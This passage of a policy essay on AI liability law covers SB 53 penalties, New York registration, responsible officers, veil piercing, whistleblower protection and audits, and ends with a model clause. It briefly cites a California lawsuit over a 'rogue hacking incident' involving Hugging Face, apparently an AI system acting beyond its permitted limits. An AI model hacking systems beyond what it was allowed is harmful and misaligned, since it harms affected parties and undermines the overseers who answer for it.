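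These exemptions would also apply to the forty volunteers, whose cheap model can shut down a water plant. A legislator could cover that case with a narrow duty that has no size threshold. If the people deciding on a release have strong evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier, they would have to get it tested before publishing the weights. The evidence could be their own results or a credible warning from someone else. The volunteer who corrected the spelling would have no such duty, because they don't decide on releases.

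The volunteers might struggle to pay for the test. If it cost as much as testing Tern's model, $300,000, it would take 15 per cent of their $2 million budget, so a public testing institute should run it for free. The volunteers could also avoid the duty by never looking for dangerous abilities. To discourage that, the institute could publish a screening test that runs on a rented computer in an afternoon, and the law could require anyone to run it before releasing a general-purpose model.

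## Making the duty enforceable

Suppose an official has worked out which of the forty volunteers chose to publish the water-plant model. The official still has to reach those volunteers, they have to be able to comply, and a fine has little effect if nobody can pay it.

### One penalty in three structures

Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The penalty clause, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own safety plan. The effect of a fine depends heavily on which developer owes it.

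The first is a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, which takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes. If reporting the accident would lose it a $500 million contract, it would gain by saying nothing even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine. The EU AI Act allows much larger fines for providers of general-purpose models, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which would be $300 million for this company.

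The second is a subsidiary that counts as large because of its parent's revenue. It rents its staff, offices and chips from the parent and keeps $40,000 in the bank.

The third is a group of ten volunteers who trained a frontier model on donated computers. They must report the accident too, but SB 53 sets no penalty for developers that are not large. If the legislature extended the penalty to them, the result would depend on how it divided the debt. Suppose a court could take $20,000 from each of nine volunteers and $600,000 from the tenth, who owns a house. With equal shares of $100,000, the state would collect

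9 × $20,000 + $100,000 = $280,000.

If each volunteer were liable for the whole sum, it would collect

9 × $20,000 + $600,000 = $780,000,

and the homeowner would pay more than three-quarters of it for having one vote in ten.

| Developer | The state can claim | The state can collect |
|---|---|---|
| Company with $10 billion in revenue | $1 million | $1 million |
| Subsidiary without assets | $1 million | $40,000 |
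| Ten volunteers under SB 53 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ten volunteers, if the law made them pay equal shares | $1 million | $280,000 |
| Ten volunteers, if the law made each liable for the whole | $1 million | $780,000 |

California's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws, alleging a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state wants $2,500 per violation, according to Bonk (2026) in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. If a court counted each of the 80 known incidents once, the total would be only $200,000. But courts can count in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court treated each misleading communication about Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants as a violation, which left the company owing about $302 million.

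The state also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An order to change a practice can be effective even against developers with no money, including the subsidiary and the volunteers, as long as they still control the model.

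### Registering before training

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that governments should register advanced AI models, much as they already register companies. She builds on her 2023 proposal with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Before offering one of its most advanced models in a country, a developer would tell the government in confidence how much compute and data it had used, what tests it had run and what it knew about the risks, but it would not have to meet any safety standard.

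Business customers would do much of the enforcement. They would face penalties for failing to check a model's registration, just as employers do for failing to check that a new hire is allowed to work in the country. An unregistered developer would lose customers even if it were abroad and no official had ever found it. The government could also suspend a registration, and customers would then have to stop using the model to comply with the law.

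This works poorly for a model that nobody buys. The volunteers give their weights away, and an attacker won't check the register. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for its own use should have to check. Under her proposal, developers also register when they offer a model to others, which would have been too late for the attack on Hugging Face.

New York's scheme starts earlier and registers developers instead of models. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), large frontier developers must have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state from January 2027. The statement must list the developer's main owners, its addresses and three contacts for officials. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.

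The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of revenue for any developer large enough to owe it. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that a spokeswoman gave no details of how the state would act against companies that don't register. New York may still act firmly, since its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

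The form has a question about who owns the developer, but none about who decides what happens to its models. Adding a question about who can approve, veto or reverse a release would take very little work and would give officials a starting point for working out who is in control.

Developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there by written mandate before putting a general-purpose model on the EU market, under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Steptoe's *Obligations for Authorized Representatives of General-Purpose AI models* (2024) explains that officials may deal with the representative as well as the developer or instead of it. The representative keeps documents for ten years and helps with investigations, but it cannot change the model.

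If the representative suspects that the developer is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the EU's AI Office why, according to *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models*. This alerts officials but can leave them without a contact when they most need one. Legislators who adopt this rule should require the representative to keep accepting legal papers until the developer appoints a replacement.

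A stricter rule would require every group to form a legal person before a large training run. Forming one is cheap; in California, a limited liability company costs $70 to register and at least $800 a year in tax. But a company also protects its members from its debts. The ten volunteers could put $1,000 into their company and keep their savings out of reach of a fine against it, so the state would collect less than if they had never formed one.

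Compulsory incorporation therefore helps only if the new body must also hold money or insurance. Hadfield makes the same point about AI agents, which would need assets or insurance if the law ever let people sue them directly. But if a group has to register a name and address and show that it can pay, there is little reason to dictate its legal form as well. Insurers might refuse to cover catastrophic accidents, and the required sum would then have to be modest, because a large one would exclude almost everyone.

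### Naming a responsible person

American food and drug law can hold individuals responsible for an organisation's failures. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), Buffalo Pharmacal bought drugs from manufacturers, put its own labels on them and shipped some that were mislabelled or adulterated. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted its president, Joseph Dotterweich, without proof that he knew about the shipments. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. It reasoned that people in his position could at least find out about such dangers, whereas the public was helpless.

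*United States v. Park* (1975) involved a much larger organisation. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, wrote to him about them, and found more when they returned. Park said he had left the matter to subordinates he trusted, but he was convicted and fined $250. The Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the problem and had not done so. Someone powerless to do either would have had a defence.

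The rule in *Park* is close to a control test because it depends on what a person could have done. An AI law could apply it to a volunteer who can withhold the weights as well as to a chief executive. More simply, ARI proposes that each developer name an officer responsible for maintaining and carrying out its safety framework. Officials would then not have to search for someone to hold responsible.

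But the named officer may have no real power. Tern could give the title to a junior lawyer who cannot see test results or delay a release. After an accident, she would take the blame for the chief executive's decision. Under *Park* she would have a defence and he probably would not, but it would be better to prevent the problem. The law could do this by recognising an appointment only if the officer has access to the model, money for tests and written authority to delay a release. Anyone who overruled the officer would take on the officer's duty.

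Personal liability can also drive away the people a developer most needs. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two executives of Quality Egg, whose eggs had caused a salmonella outbreak, although the government had found no evidence that either man knew of the contamination. A well-paid executive may accept that risk, but an unpaid volunteer probably won't. If running the safety tests brings a 1 per cent chance of owing $1 million, the expected cost is $10,000. A volunteer who corrects spelling faces no such cost, so volunteers may choose that kind of work over safety testing.

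Penalties for individuals should therefore be civil and capped, and should apply only to those who failed to take reasonable steps. Prison would be hard to justify except for people who knew of a grave danger and hid it.

### Liability for the whole or for a share

When ten people decide together to release a model, each should owe the whole duty to test it, so none of them can meet the duty by doing a tenth of the testing. One proper test by any of them satisfies the duty for all ten.

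Full liability also suits compensation, because the victims of an attack on a water plant should be paid even if some of the ten have disappeared. Under EU data protection law, for example, someone harmed by unlawful processing can recover the entire loss from any controller responsible for it, and that controller can then reclaim the others' shares.

Fines are different because they are meant to punish and deter. A fine should reflect each person's part in the decision. Taking $600,000 from the homeowner would punish her for having a house and teach other people with property to stay out of such groups.

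Dividing a fine gives each party a reason to blame the others. New York's law expressly lets a large developer argue that another person or factor caused the harm, as the New York State Senate's text shows. Sorting out ten such arguments could cost more than the fine brings in. Equal shares would be a sensible default, with a reduction for anyone who can show that they played a smaller part.

### Collecting from a parent company

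The subsidiary with $40,000 has a rich parent, but the parent is a separate legal person. A court can sometimes disregard that separation and make the parent pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. In California, the state would have to show, beyond the unpaid debt, that the two companies were so closely bound together that they were not really separate, and that treating them as separate would be unjust.

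*Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) shows how reluctant courts can be to hold owners liable for harm their companies cause. A New York taxi injured a pedestrian. The company that owned the taxi had two cabs and only the $10,000 of insurance the law required, and its owner allegedly had nine more companies like it. The state's highest court held that these facts did not make the owner personally liable, and said the legislature should raise the minimum if it was too low.

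Robert Thompson's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991), a study of about 1,600 American cases, found that courts pierced the veil in about 40 per cent of them, but never to make the shareholders of a publicly traded company pay its debts. John Matheson's *The Modern Law of Corporate Groups* (2009) looked only at parent companies and their subsidiaries and found a rate of about 20 per cent. Both figures probably overstate a regulator's chances, because people tend to pursue such claims only when the facts look promising.

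A safety law can avoid most of this difficulty by making the parent directly liable for decisions it controls, as a parent that runs a polluting plant is under *Bestfoods*. If the parent had told the subsidiary to hide the accident, the parent itself would owe the penalty.

That leaves the parent that gives no instructions but keeps its subsidiary short of money. Since SB 53 already counts the parent's revenue, the legislature could require a company that controls a large developer to guarantee the developer's fines. This would weaken limited liability, but only up to the amount of the fine, and it would remove the advantage of putting a dangerous project in a company with few assets.

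### When no developer answers

When officials cannot reach a developer, they can turn to its cloud company or model repository, as the court did with the companies that hosted Ooki DAO's website. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further. Companies renting out enough computing power to train a covered model would have had to identify the customer and be able to shut the work down.

Suppliers have strong reasons to be overcautious. Suppose a repository earns $200 a month from a group that publishes medical models. If the repository thinks there is a 0.1 per cent chance that hosting them will lead to a $1 million fine, its expected loss is $1,000, so it will drop the group, since it faces no fine for removing harmless models.

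Suppliers should therefore have narrow duties. They could record who rents very large amounts of computing power and obey orders about specific models. Officials should try the developer first unless the danger is immediate. ARI's 72-hour limit on emergency orders would suit these orders too. These measures would not reach volunteers who train models on their own machines, or copies of the weights that people already have.

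### Evidence that only the developer holds

Officials cannot apply these rules without knowing who made a decision, and the developer usually holds most of the evidence. California served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in September 2026, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). California still said in its November complaint that OpenAI's lack of transparency left the true extent of the violations unknown, the Associated Press reports. OpenAI describes its efforts to understand the incident as extensive and transparent.

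Legal form affects what officials can demand. In *Bellis v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a partner in a three-person law firm could not use his privilege against self-incrimination to withhold the firm's records. A volunteer might have more protection against a demand for private messages.

An insider can reveal a conversation that nobody wrote down, such as the foundation chair's advice over dinner that Tern's tests could wait. SB 53 protects employees who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. If an employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Every quarter, they must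 pass these reports to their officers and directors, withholding each report from anyone it accuses.

These protections apply only to employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The nine outsiders who vote on Tern's releases and the forty volunteers are not employees. A better rule would protect anyone who works on a model, paid or unpaid, and would treat removal from the group's chat server as retaliation.

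Whistleblowers come forward only if they are brave enough and happen to know the relevant facts. Audits are more regular, and an auditor can check whether the safety officer saw the test results before each release and whether anyone overruled her. Illinois will require independent audits from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

An auditor that depends on a developer for its income may not look very hard for problems. Under ARI's proposal, government examiners would do all the work at first. If enough qualified private auditors emerged, their fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Eventually each developer would choose one auditor for each kind of risk and the government would assign another. A marked difference between the two auditors' findings would prompt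 a review. A whistleblower's report could also trigger an extra examination, and the examiners would use it to decide where to look.

Auditors still need a record of who made each safety decision. SB 53 makes developers keep for five years whatever they redact from published documents, but it does not expressly require such a record. The law could require one. If the record were missing, officials could presume that everyone with registered power over the decision had taken part, which would give those people a reason to make sure someone kept it. For the forty volunteers, a saved message listing who agreed to the release would be enough.

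### A model clause

This clause determines who must perform safety duties and who pays if they don't. The rest of the law would set the duties, thresholds and sums of money.

| Clause | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Before starting a training run above the threshold, the people launching it must register a name, an address for legal papers, proof that they can pay a fine, and a list of who can make, veto or reverse each safety decision. | Officials have nobody to notify and nothing to collect. |
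| 2. A registered body that develops a model owes the safety duties for it. If there is no such body, the people who make a safety decision owe its duties together, and any of them can perform a duty for all. | Everyone assumes that somebody else will run the test. |
| 3. Anyone else who directs a safety decision answers for it too. Anyone who can veto one must consider serious warnings they receive and record their answer. | A parent company or charity gives the orders and its subsidiary takes the blame. |
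| 4. The developer must name a safety officer with access to the model, money for tests and authority to delay a release. Anyone who overrules the officer takes on the officer's duty. | The officer has a title but no power. |
| 5. Nobody is liable for failing to do something beyond their power, unless they gave up that power without first assessing the risk. | The law punishes people who cannot comply, or rewards people for giving up control. |
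| 6. Those responsible for a decision are each liable to victims for the whole loss. They pay fines in shares, with a cap for individuals. A controlling company guarantees its subsidiary's fines. | Victims go unpaid, volunteers avoid safety work, or a group hides its money from the state. |
| 7. If officials cannot reach the developer, or it refuses to act, a supplier of computing or hosting must obey a specific order. The order lapses after 72 hours unless officials ask a court to extend it. | A dangerous model keeps running, or suppliers cut off harmless customers to be safe. |
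| 8. The developer must record who made each safety decision and on what evidence, and a large developer must let an independent auditor check the record. If it is missing, officials may presume that everyone with registered power over the decision took part. | Only the developer knows who decided. |
| 9. Nobody may punish an employee, contractor or volunteer for reporting a serious danger or a breach of these rules. | The people who know about a danger keep quiet. |
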